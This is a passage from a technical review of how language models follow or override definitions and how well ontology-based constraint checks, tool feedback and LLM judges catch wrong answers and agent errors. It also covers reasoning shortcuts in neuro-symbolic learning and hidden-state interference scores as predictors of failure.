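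These figures probably understate the models' knowledge of the terms. The prompt shown in the paper includes the definition but not the term it defines. If the models did not see the term, they had to infer it from the text, and a complete definition of one concept can look like a poor definition of another. The question "Is this technical definition correct?" may also make criticism more likely, and Ejaz and colleagues tried only one wording. Some shortened definitions may still be acceptable, and no human experts took the test for comparison. The models are clearly biased towards rejecting definitions, but this may reflect a strict standard as much as a lack of knowledge. Ejaz and colleagues advise users to include the definitions of important terms in the prompt.

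### When a definition contradicts common usage

That advice works only if models follow the definitions they receive, including unusual ones. *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (2023) tested older models on scientific and financial concepts, using either correct or deliberately altered definitions. The smaller Llama 2 models performed about the same with both, which suggests that they largely ignored the change. Larger models were generally better at following altered definitions, but Falcon 180B behaved like the small Llama models despite having more than twice as many parameters as the largest Llama 2 model.

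*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models with 30 questions about logic and digital circuits. Some questions redefine an operator or a component. If a model uses the standard meaning anyway, the researchers call this "semantic override". In other questions, the correct response is to point out missing information or a contradiction. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of correct answers.

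| Item type | Items | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined operator or component | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Ambiguous hardware term | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Missing information | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Contradiction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Question that is easy to misread | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum | 30 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Published overall score | | 90% | 90% | 80% |

In one item, AB means "A or B" (A + B) instead of the usual "A and B". The model has to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro used the standard meaning and answered B.

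Thota and colleagues base their conclusion that models have persistent difficulty with redefinitions on four wrong answers across three models. Six correct answers out of seven are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. The published figures are also inconsistent, because a score of 90% means 27 correct answers, but the results by item type add up to 28 for both Claude and GPT.

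The items also require models to accept some unusual statements and reject others. In one item, the prompt states that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, though it normally outputs 0 for those inputs. Claude rejected the statement and lost the point, because the researchers meant it as a definition. In another, the prompt presents a false law of logic, and the model earns the point by rejecting it. A model can respond correctly to both only if the prompt makes clear which statements are definitions and which are claims.

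### A redefinition that works until the next sentence

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) ran a much larger test, on Qwen2.5 14B. They told the model to interpret one ordinary word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". They tested all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words. On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. So the model can follow a redefinition that conflicts with what it has learned about a word.

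They then inserted another sentence between the redefinition and the sentence to complete. Such sentences had little effect without a redefinition, but after a redefinition their effect depended on how they used the words. The table gives simplified examples in which "letter" is redefined as "mouse".

| Inserted sentence | What it suggests | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs | "Letter" means mouse | Almost none |
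| She posted the letter | "Letter" keeps its usual meaning | Preference for "letter" weakens |
| The mouse eats crumbs | A mouse is still called "mouse" | "Mouse" becomes the preferred word again |
| She posted the mouse | "Mouse" means letter | "Mouse" becomes the preferred word again |

Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treats a redefinition as evidence, which later text can revise, whereas in an ontology an example of usage never changes a definition. But some of these reversals are not errors, because the instruction concerns how to interpret "letter" and doesn't forbid calling a mouse a mouse. Producing "mouse" after "The mouse eats crumbs" is consistent with it. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their task measures which word the model produces, while the instruction is about interpretation. Asking the model what "letter" refers to in a given sentence would test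 interpretation more directly.

The 870 pairs also reuse the same 30 words and their sentences, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The results also come from a single model. Still, the first result shows that semantic override is not inevitable. Sobotka and colleagues similarly found that when a prompt implied a different grouping of invented entities from the one in the training text, the models followed the prompt. However, invented names are easier to regroup than familiar words because they lack a long history of ordinary use.

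### Grandmothers who are male

The test closest to an ontology asks a model to write a formal definition. Hitzler (2026), in *Some Advances in Neurosymbolic AI Related to Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, describes an experiment that he and Adrita Barua carried out with facts about families. The model reads, for example, that Dora is female and has a child, Rosanna, who has a child, Valentina. It also reads who is a grandmother and who is not, and must find a definition that fits. The correct answer is

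Female and (hasChild some (hasChild some Person)),

which describes a female who has a child who has a child. In the counterfactual version, the researchers swapped the genders, so that the correct definition of "grandmother" begins with "Male". The table gives the number of correct definitions out of nine.

| Model | Original | Genders swapped | Genders swapped, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
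| GPT-4o | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The test uses only nine definitions, and both models are old. But the comparison is more informative than a single score from seven items, because the same nine definitions appear in both versions and both models did worse after the swap. The perfect scores on the original version do not establish that the models used the examples, since a model that knows the word "grandmother" can write the definition without them. Conventional reasoning software treats the name of a class as a label, so it would produce the same definition for a class called "C17". Giving the models such neutral names would show how many of the errors come from the familiar words.

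In the last column, the model received feedback on whether its definition was correct and could try again. Hitzler proposes having language models suggest solutions and conventional reasoning software check them, since checking a definition is often much easier than finding one. The check works here because the facts about the family determine which definitions are correct, regardless of the usual meaning of "grandmother".

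## What do ontology checks catch when a model acts under them?

Hitzler's checker could test whether a definition was correct against the facts about the family. There is usually no such answer key when a model answers new questions or changes database records. Developers can still use an ontology as a constraint layer, software that applies explicit rules to check or restrict a model's outputs or actions. Because the constraint layer can itself be wrong, evaluating it requires both its catch rate (the share of wrong answers it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers it flags).

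### Before, during or after the answer

Suppose an ontology contains the axiom that only people have birth dates. A developer can put the axiom in the prompt, but the model may fail to apply it, as happened with some redefined words. The developer can also build it into a tool, so that the function for recording a birth date rejects any subject that is not a person. A third option is a separate program that checks the finished answer against the axiom and prompts the model to try again if they conflict.

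Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, argue that business systems control what goes into a model much more strictly than what comes out. Their platform puts definitions in the prompt, limits which tools an agent can see and requires human approval for sensitive steps. They propose a check on outputs but have not built it.

The test of the prompt covered 50 tasks from five industries, two of them in Vietnam. Three models did each task three times under four conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.58 without the ontology to 0.77 with it. The gains were clearest in whether business figures fell within the expected ranges and whether answers suited the reader's role. They were about twice as large in the Vietnamese industries, which the models had probably read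 less about. But the model scored 0.83 when given plain paragraphs drawn from the same documents, and the difference between the two formats was not significant on any measure for this model. The ontology made answers worse on some well-known terms. For the "combined ratio", a standard insurance measure, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.50.

The correct answers came from the same ontology that the models had in their prompts, so the gains mainly show that models use information they receive. Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the answers, including its own, and no human experts checked its scores. The experiment covers one platform, which Luong Tuan developed.

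### From "C" to "degree Celsius"

Building an ontology's rules into a model's tools gives the model immediate feedback. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) had a language model read an ontology and write functions for adding data to a knowledge graph. A second model then read chemistry articles and could change the graph only through these functions. Formal axioms about classes, datatypes and required values became checks in the code, while comments in the ontology became written guidance.

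In one case, an article described heating a mixture "at 120 C for 12 h". The model called the function for recording a temperature with the value 120 and the unit "C". The ontology allows only units from a fixed list, so the function rejected the call and returned an error that named the field and the allowed values, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The model called the function again with "degree Celsius", and the function created the record.

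The check works here because the list of units is complete and the error message contains the answer. But the check doesn't compare the record with the article, so if the model had chosen "kelvin", the function would presumably have accepted 120 kelvin (about −153 °C) as the temperature to which the chemists heated the mixture.

The evaluation used 6,705 human-annotated items from 30 articles about metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-like molecules. The overall F1 score was 0.826. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the feedback by disabling the code that returned it.

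| Information extracted | F1 with feedback | F1 without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the synthesis | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Measurements that characterise the product | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Building units of the molecule | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| Chemicals used | 0.736 | 0.724 |

Only the synthesis steps improved much. Without feedback, the model more often left out or confused step numbers, split one step into several and used placeholder values. These faults lowered the score because fixed queries retrieved each record from the graph, and a record without the necessary links counted as missing. So the feedback clearly helped the model produce complete, well-formed records, but the experiment provides less evidence that it corrected false ones.

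For chemicals, every item the model extracted was correct, but it found only 58% of the items it should have. The checks are unlikely to be the main cause of the omissions, since the score was almost the same without them. The study covers one ontology and one kind of article, and it doesn't report how often the functions rejected correct data.

### Three questions about Dublin

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, measured false alarms directly. In their experiments, a model answers a question by writing a query in SPARQL, the standard language for querying knowledge graphs. A program then checks the query, and the data it matches, against an ontology. They explain the possible outcomes with an invented ontology in which only people have birth dates and birthplaces, every birthplace is a place, and no city is a person.

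| Question | What the query looks up | Is the query right? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | No | Caught, because Dublin is a city and no city is a person |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Yes | False alarm, because the ontology does not declare "population" |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | No | Missed, because people do have birthplaces and Dublin is a place |

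The query for Dublin's birth date also returns nothing, so running it would reveal the problem. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore compare every ontology with a simple rule that prompts the model to try again whenever its query returns no results.

The program raises the false alarm about population because it uses a closed-world reading, which counts any property the ontology doesn't declare as an error. It reads domain and range axioms the same way, so it also flags a query for a birth date if the data lack a statement that the subject is a person.

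### Where the ontologies came from

The main tests used UniProt, a large public database of proteins, and compared ontologies from three sources:

- The curated ontology was the one that UniProt's own experts publish, without changes.
- The data-derived ontology was an automatic summary of the classes and properties that occur together in the data. It accepted any pattern that occurred at least five times.
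- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote further ontologies from that summary and a sample of entries. For some of them, the researchers masked the identifiers with meaningless names, so that the model was less likely to reproduce the published ontology from memory.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open models from the Qwen, GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek families each answered 210 questions three times. The questions ranged from simple lookups to ones that required combining, filtering or counting results. The researchers generated them from templates and paired each with a correct query, so they could score every answer exactly. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the program could check, and about 15.5% of these were wrong.

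The researchers fixed their main hypotheses and statistical tests before running the test questions. The tests comparing the ontologies as checks used artificial faults, made by altering correct queries. The catch and false-alarm rates for real answers come from exploratory analyses, but they are more relevant to practice.

### Flags on real answers

The table shows what the checks flagged when the models had no ontology in their prompts. The counts of flagged answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages. The last two columns show what happened when the model received the reason for the flag and had one chance to revise its answer. The LLM judge is the answering model itself, which rereads the question, the query, the results and the answer.

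| Check | Wrong answers flagged (of 524) | Correct answers flagged (of 2,859) | Share of flags that were right | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 99 (18.9%) | 480 (16.8%) | 17% | 28 | 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 43 (8.2%) | 100 (3.5%) | 30% | 3 | 1 |
| LLM judge | 211 (40.3%) | 463 (16.2%) | 31% | 40 | 83 |
| Query returned nothing | 13 (2.5%) | 3 (0.1%) | 81% | 2 | 0 |

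The curated ontology caught more than twice as many wrong answers as the data-derived one, but it also flagged nearly five times as many correct ones. Only 17% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 15.5% expected from flagging at random, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The ontologies that Claude wrote from masked summaries caught 5.0% of wrong answers and flagged 1.8% of correct ones. Of the three it wrote from the ordinary summary, two caught fewer than 9% of wrong answers, while the third caught 43.4% and flagged 24.3% of correct ones.

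The checks looked much better on the artificial faults, where the curated ontology caught 60.1% and the data-derived one caught 75.6%. But 79.2% of the faulty queries returned nothing, so the simple rule caught more than either ontology and raised no false alarms. Models' actual wrong answers were almost always based on plausible results, so tests with artificial faults can greatly overstate what a check adds.

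The registered tests confirmed that the curated ontology raises more false alarms than the data-derived and masked ones. It flagged 15.0% of the correct queries, while the data-derived ontology flagged 9.7% and the masked ontologies about 1.2%. Part of the data-derived ontology's advantage comes from being tested on the same data that its rules summarise. The masked ontologies raised the fewest false alarms, but they also caught fewer of the faulty queries that still returned results.

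### What happened after a flag

Despite its many false alarms, the curated check slightly increased the number of correct answers. After a retry, 28 wrong answers became correct and five correct ones became wrong, a net gain of 23 among 3,383 answers. The models kept about 99% of the correct answers that the check had flagged, so the false alarms mostly wasted time and money. Half of the retries took more than 46 seconds and about 66,000 tokens. A model that deferred to the check more often might have lost more correct answers.

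The LLM judge caught twice as many wrong answers as the curated ontology at a similar false-alarm rate, but acting on its flags made the final answers worse. This may be because the judge's objections referred to the question itself, which could have made them more persuasive than a message about a violated axiom, even when they were mistaken.

The content of the message made no detectable difference with the curated check. The model corrected 28% of flagged wrong answers after the specific message, compared with 20% after a simple request to check again, but it also changed slightly more correct answers to wrong ones. Combining the curated and data-derived checks did not help either, since it added only about three catches to the curated check's total, along with 28 false alarms.

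The value of a flag also depends on how often the model is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 11.8% of 170 human-written UniProt questions right, compared with 95.6% of the generated ones. Most flags on the human-written questions were correct simply because most answers were wrong. The curated check still did better than random flags on these questions, by 8.7 percentage points, but it did no better than random on similar questions about Rhea, a database of chemical reactions.

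Other checks from the literature had similar problems. The Ontology-based Query Check, for example, had reportedly increased accuracy on a set of business questions, but when Orzechowski and colleagues applied all eight of its published rules to UniProt, it flagged 88% of the wrong answers and 90% of the correct ones.

### Which rules raised the false alarms

To find the source of the false alarms, they switched on the curated ontology's rules one kind at a time.

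| Rules in use | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Adding domain and range | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Adding disjointness | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Adding the rule that the ontology must declare every term | 18.9% | 16.8% |

About half of the flags from the class rules alone were right, but they caught only about 16 wrong answers. Domain and range flags were right no more often than random ones. The disjointness axioms, which made the contradiction about Dublin clear, added no new flags. UniProt's ontology has only seven pairs of disjoint classes, and the other rules had already flagged every answer that violated these axioms.

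Two annotators examined 32 false alarms from four graphs without knowing which model had given each answer. All 32 flagged answers were correct. The annotators agreed that 17 of the false alarms were due to a term the ontology did not declare and 11 to the closed-world reading.

### Ontologies that contradict their own data

Many published ontologies do not fully describe the data they accompany. UniProt's ontology requires decimal values for the property "maximum", but all 139 values in the data are integers. It also allows only one value per subject for five other properties, yet some subjects have two, including 82 entries for one property and 3,859 citations for the other four. These mismatches are contradictions even under an open-world reading.

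Such contradictions don't show whether the data or the ontology is wrong. Somebody may have entered a second value by mistake, or the one-value limit may be too strict. A program that treats the ontology as correct will attribute the error to the data, or to a model that reports the data accurately. But none of the false alarms in the audit came from these contradictions, and gaps in the ontology caused far more trouble.

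Rhea's ontology leaves out four properties that each appear between 15,032 and 90,295 times in its data. On Rhea, the curated check flagged 23–63% of correct answers, depending on the model. On a private graph with nearly a billion triples, 94% of the triples used identifiers that differed from the ontology's, mostly renamed versions of its terms. The check flagged 56–73% of correct answers on that graph. After an expert spent three hours matching the names, the share of correct answers flagged rose to 70–85%. This may be because rules that previously had nothing to apply to now took effect.

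Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that publishers compare an ontology with a summary of the data before each release. The comparison would reveal missing terms and violated axioms, but someone would still have to decide which ones to correct. If publishers changed the ontology to fit the data, it could no longer detect errors there. The data-derived ontology already has this limitation because it accepts any mistake that occurs five times.

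### Why a change of meaning goes unnoticed

The artificial faults included 245 queries in which the researchers changed the meaning but kept the form. For example, they replaced a maximum with a minimum, counted distinct items instead of all items, or removed a grouping. The curated, data-derived and masked ontologies caught none of the 245.

Suppose a question asks for the heaviest protein in a certain group, but the query finds the lightest. An ontology check won't catch the error, because the query still looks up a valid property of proteins, their mass, and returns a value of the right datatype. The check uses only the query, its results and the ontology, but finding the error requires comparing the query with the question.

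Making the ontology more accurate would not solve this problem. An ontology describes which statements make sense in a domain, and a query for the lightest protein makes sense. About 41% of the altered queries returned no results, so running them would have shown that something was wrong, but the rest gave no such sign. One of the ontologies that Claude wrote from the ordinary summary flagged 25.7% of the changes, but it also flagged 29.4% of the correct queries, so its flags didn't distinguish altered queries from correct ones. The LLM judge, which had access to the question, caught all 41 of the changes it examined.

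Real mistakes were often of this type. The annotators also classified 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, and agreed on the kind of error in 41. In 21 cases, the model had followed the wrong links through the graph, like the query that looks for people born in Dublin instead of its founders. In 13, it had used the wrong filter or scope. Checking classes and properties alone could have caught almost none of the missed errors, even with a correct ontology.

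### One ontology in two roles

An ontology can be more useful in the prompt than in a check, at least for weaker models. Gemma answered 15.7% of the UniProt questions correctly without an ontology, 44.4% with the curated one in its prompt and 52.7% with the data-derived one. Checking against the curated ontology and retrying raised its score by only one point. Claude Sonnet was right about 95% of the time in every condition, so it had little room to improve. Across the seven models, the data-derived ontology in the prompt beat the curated one by 2.1 points, but this difference did not appear on Rhea.

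Each check caught a smaller share of the wrong answers when its own ontology was also in the prompt. The curated check caught 14.3 percentage points fewer with the curated ontology in the prompt than with the data-derived one. For the data-derived check, the drop was 4.8 points.

This is probably because a model that has read the rules makes fewer of the mistakes they can detect. The remaining mistakes fit the ontology, so checking them against it again reveals little. The benefits of using the ontology in the prompt and as a check therefore overlap, which doesn't mean that the answers are worse. An error in the ontology could also mislead the model into a mistake that then passes the check, although the annotators found few cases of this. The researchers think developers are most likely to put the data-derived ontology in the prompt and use the curated one as the check. In this arrangement,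 a retry raised accuracy on UniProt by one point. On a business graph, the same arrangement lowered one Qwen model's accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Valid calls with the wrong meaning

These problems matter more when a model changes records than when it only looks things up. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models in a simulated company where 11 agents from six departments handle incidents, personnel cases, emails and approvals. Each agent can use only its own department's systems and must ask others for help with the rest. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks.

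In many of the failures, the agent chose the right kind of tool and the call succeeded, but the resulting record had the wrong meaning. The table lists examples and the reasons a check based only on classes and allowed values would accept them.

| What the task required | What the agent recorded | Why the record looks valid |
|---|---|---|
| Link an article to an incident as "applied" | "Suggested" | Both are allowed kinds of link |
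| Create an incident in the category "software" | "Inquiry-help" | Both are allowed categories |
| Create a personnel task with the status "ready" | "Draft" | Both are allowed statuses |
| Assign a case to a particular employee | A different employee | Both are employees |
| Update incident INC_051 | A new incident, INC_101 | Both are incidents |

In these systems, "applied" means the article solved the problem, while "suggested" means only that it might. Someone who later searched for proven solutions would not find an article wrongly marked "suggested". Yu and colleagues describe such cases in detail but don't count them, so it is unclear what share of the failures these cases explain.

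Stricter tools could prevent some of these errors. For the linked article, the agent put "applied" in a field called "link_type", but the tool's field was called "used_as". The tool ignored the unknown field and filled in its default value, "suggested". If it had rejected the unknown field and listed the valid ones, the agent could have corrected the call, as the chemistry agent did with "degree Celsius". Requiring declared terms raised many false alarms on UniProt because the ontology was incomplete. A closed-world reading is much safer for a tool's list of fields, which is normally complete because its developers decide which fields exist. Rejecting unknown fields would still not help if the agent used the correct field and entered "suggested".

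Rejecting a call also doesn't guarantee that the agent will correct it properly. The agent that should have updated INC_051 searched for it in the wrong field and found nothing. It concluded that the incident did not exist and created a new one. Other agents then linked an article to the new incident and sent emails about the work, so the mistake spread through records that all looked consistent. In another task, GPT-5.4 mistook the phrase "the former" for a name and searched for an employee called "Former Former". The search failed, and the agent gave up without doing any of the task.

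Similar errors occur outside business systems. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of how agents fail, describes a literature search tool that returned articles from 2024 when the request was for articles from 2020. Every result was a real article with a valid date, so a type check would miss the error, but comparing the dates with the requested year would catch it.

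## Does a mismatch in concepts predict failure under symbolic constraints?

The company agents' valid but wrong records could come from misreading the request, putting the right value in the wrong field, or having a concept that differs from the ontology's. There is good evidence that mismatched concepts can cause errors that a constraint layer accepts, though most of it comes from systems that are not language models. The further claim that a mismatch measured in advance predicts which errors occur is largely untested.

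### Right answers from the wrong concepts

The clearest cases come from neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises concepts in the input and a logical component draws conclusions from them. The concepts are often unlabelled, so the network learns them only from whether the final conclusions are right.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because either one requires a stop, the network can label pedestrians as red lights and the car will still stop every time. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system satisfies every rule while attaching the wrong meaning to its symbols. It becomes dangerous when the rules change. If a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the network may label a pedestrian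 as a red light, and the car may drive towards them.

Another kind of shortcut is to satisfy a rule by never meeting its condition. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a network that must learn to recognize the handwritten digit 6 without labels, using only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, and so learn nothing about sixes. Similarly, a system that never classifies anyone as a vendor satisfies the rule that every vendor must have a tax number.

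### Vendor, customer and auditor

Suppose a company trains software to sort business partners into vendors, customers and auditors. The software has three symbols with these names, but no labelled examples. The only rule is that a partner signs the audit report if and only if it is an auditor, and the training data show who signed. If each kind of partner gets a different symbol, there are six possible mappings.

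| Symbol for real vendors | Symbol for real customers | Symbol for real auditors | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Customer | Auditor | Yes |
| Customer | Vendor | Auditor | Yes |
| Vendor | Auditor | Customer | No |
| Auditor | Customer | Vendor | No |
| Customer | Auditor | Vendor | No |
| Auditor | Vendor | Customer | No |

Two of the six mappings satisfy the rule, and only one of them is correct. Software that learned the other would pass every check until another program used its output. For example, a program that pays everyone assigned the symbol "vendor" would pay the company's customers.

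A new rule helps only if it treats vendors and customers differently. The disjointness axiom "no vendor is a customer" doesn't help, because it still holds when the two symbols are swapped. The rule "a partner receives payment for goods if and only if it is a vendor" removes the wrong mapping, provided the training data include such payments. A single labelled vendor would also remove it.

That last repair works only if each kind of partner must have its own symbol. Without that requirement, there are 27 possible mappings, and four satisfy the original rule, including one that maps both vendors and customers to "vendor". Labelling one vendor still leaves two of the four, but the payment rule leaves only the correct one.

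The same assumption matters in a standard test with handwritten digits. The training data contain only the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Takemura and Inoue note that three mappings from the images to the digits 0 to 4 satisfy all four sums. In one wrong mapping, the system reads a 2 as 3, a 3 as 2 and a 4 as 3, which gives 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. If every digit must get a different symbol, only the correct mapping remains.

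### Checking rules before using them

Developers can look for such ambiguities before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic solver to list every mapping that satisfies a set of rules. If the solver finds a mapping other than the intended one, the method adds a label that excludes it and searches again.

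A quick test for ambiguity is to swap each pair of symbols and see whether the rules still hold. If they hold after at least one swap, the rules are ambiguous, but they can also be ambiguous when every swap breaks them. Suppose the rules state that the afternoon shift follows the morning shift, the night shift follows the afternoon shift, and the morning shift follows the night shift. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but a system that calls morning "afternoon", afternoon "night" and night "morning" satisfies all three.

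Fixing the meaning of one shift removes this ambiguity, while other sets of rules need more labels. With r symbols and k wrong mappings that satisfy the rules, a learner needs at least

⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

labels to find the correct mapping, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In one example from Takemura and colleagues, four images stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules state only that the first and fourth add up to 3, as do the second and third. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy these rules, so k is 7 and the minimum is two labels. Labelling the first image leaves two mappings, and labelling the second settles the matter.

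This method requires someone to list the intended meanings, and the search can become very slow for large sets of rules. Labelling concepts can also take a lot of work. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that labelling concepts prevented shortcuts in simple arithmetic and logic tasks but not in a driving task with real images. Methods without labels take less work but are less reliable. For example, requiring the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts stops it from giving two different digits the same symbol, but it could still swap their symbols.

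Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and compare their concepts. If one network confuses pedestrians with red lights and another does the opposite, their disagreement shows which concepts the rules don't determine. This doesn't correct the concepts, but users can see which ones not to trust and which would benefit most from labels.

### What carries over to language models

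A language model learns the word "vendor" from many invoices, contracts and news reports, rather than from one company's rules. This text probably does much of what labels would do to fix the word's meaning. So although both mappings in the example satisfy the rule, that doesn't mean a language model is likely to use the wrong one.

Marconato and colleagues expect training on large amounts of data to separate many basic concepts. They consider it an open question whether language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. They cite *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) for a related problem. A model prompted to produce both the symbols and a program for solving a task may produce symbols that do not match the input and still get high accuracy.

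If the rules still hold when "vendor" and "customer" trade places, a check based on those rules can't detect a model that consistently swaps them, however the model learned. But if a database already lists Acme as a vendor, that entry works like a label. With a disjointness axiom, which says that nothing can be both a vendor and a customer, the check can then reject a record that calls Acme a customer. It can't catch the same error for a new partner, because the database has no entry to compare with the record.

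Symbolic checks on language models can also miss wrong answers that satisfy the rules. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) studies systems in which a model translates a problem, such as a seating plan, into formal constraints for a solver. If the translation is malformed, the solver returns an error and the model can try again. But if the model turns "Ann must sit next to Bob" into a constraint that keeps them apart, the solver may return a plan that meets the constraints but seats them apart. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes tools for industrial agents that reject any identifier missing from the ontology, but an identifier for the wrong machine would pass that check if it were in the ontology. On UniProt, too, the ontology checks missed most of the models' wrong answers.

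Constraint layers can accept wrong answers from language models, but these cases don't show that mismatched concepts caused the errors. For example, the company agent that recorded "suggested" instead of "applied" had the right concept but used the wrong field name.

A model can also have the right concept and still answer wrongly. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) studies questions with an unstated requirement that a sensible answer must meet. It argues that many failures occur because the model represents the requirement internally but does not use it when choosing an answer. If so, a mismatch score based on hidden states would miss these failures, even if it measured the concepts accurately.

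### Predicting errors from angles

The best evidence that internal concepts can predict errors comes from *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They used only a model's hidden states for separate concepts to predict which combinations of those concepts it would handle badly. Their explanation is that a model represents more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so some of the directions that represent concepts must overlap. In theory, the model could still separate the concepts perfectly if only a few were active at once, but in practice noise makes overlapping directions harder to tell apart.

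They measure the overlap with a score called compositional interference. If S is the set of directions that represent the concepts in a task, and a_i is one of those directions, the score is

CI = max over i of (1/|S|) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|.

The score is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one direction and all the others, divided by the number of directions. For example, if directions A, B and C have cosines of 0.6 between A and B, 0.1 between A and C, and 0.2 between B and C, then B has the largest sum, 0.8, and the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. With only two directions, the score is half their absolute cosine, so it is zero when they are perpendicular.

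The synthetic test used SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice" that a model must turn into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands in the training set, then tested them on new commands.

The second test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. It calculated the interference between the separate hidden states for "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". It included only questions for which the model answered each step correctly on its own, so a failure on the full question was a failure to combine the steps.

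In the third test, models had to recall facts in ten languages other than English. The score compared the hidden state for the English version of a fact with a set of directions typical of the other language, so it could be computed without translating the question.

Lu and colleagues ranked the test items from highest to lowest interference and measured how well this ranking identified failures. They used PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of failures among the top-ranked items, averaged over all possible cut-offs. A random ranking scores the same as the overall failure rate. The table shows some of the results.

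| Test | Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, trained on 4% of commands | Transformer with 12 dimensions | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| Two-step questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
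| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

For Llama 3.2 3B, the ranking beat the failure rate in all ten languages. For two other models, it did so in 19 of 20 cases, all except Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese data, may recall some facts in Chinese without going through English.

### How strong is the prediction?

The ranking is clearly better than chance, but most of the gains are modest, ranging from 0.05 to 0.10 on the two-step questions. Llama's value of 0.873 is high mostly because it got 78% of the questions wrong. The language models are also small and several generations old.

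Llama's hidden states for two-step questions cluster by question type, and Lu and colleagues' result for these questions depends on first subtracting each cluster's average. Without this step, the ranking scored 0.778, slightly below the failure rate, and higher interference went with more correct answers. They explain that interference predicted failure within each group of questions, but pooling the groups hid this pattern because they differed in both difficulty and typical interference. This is plausible, but it means anyone using the score must first find the right clusters.

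Word frequency is an obvious alternative explanation, because models may represent rare concepts less distinctly and also use them less accurately. Lu and colleagues could test this only on SCAN, where they had the complete training data. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with errors than concept frequency or co-occurrence did. But all the correlations were weak, and those for interference never exceeded 0.28 in absolute value.

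In another experiment, they trained SCAN models on identical data with different random starting points and kept 75. For each model, they compared how well its own ranking and the other 74 models' rankings predicted its errors. When they ordered all 75 rankings from worst to best, the model's own came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. The difference was statistically significant but small. Most of what the ranking captures in this setting seems to be common to all models trained on the same data, and only a little is specific to the individual model.

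### Interference is not distance from a graph

The interference score compares a model's concepts with each other, not with WordNet or any other curated graph. Even if it predicted errors perfectly, that would not show that a mismatch with an ontology causes them.

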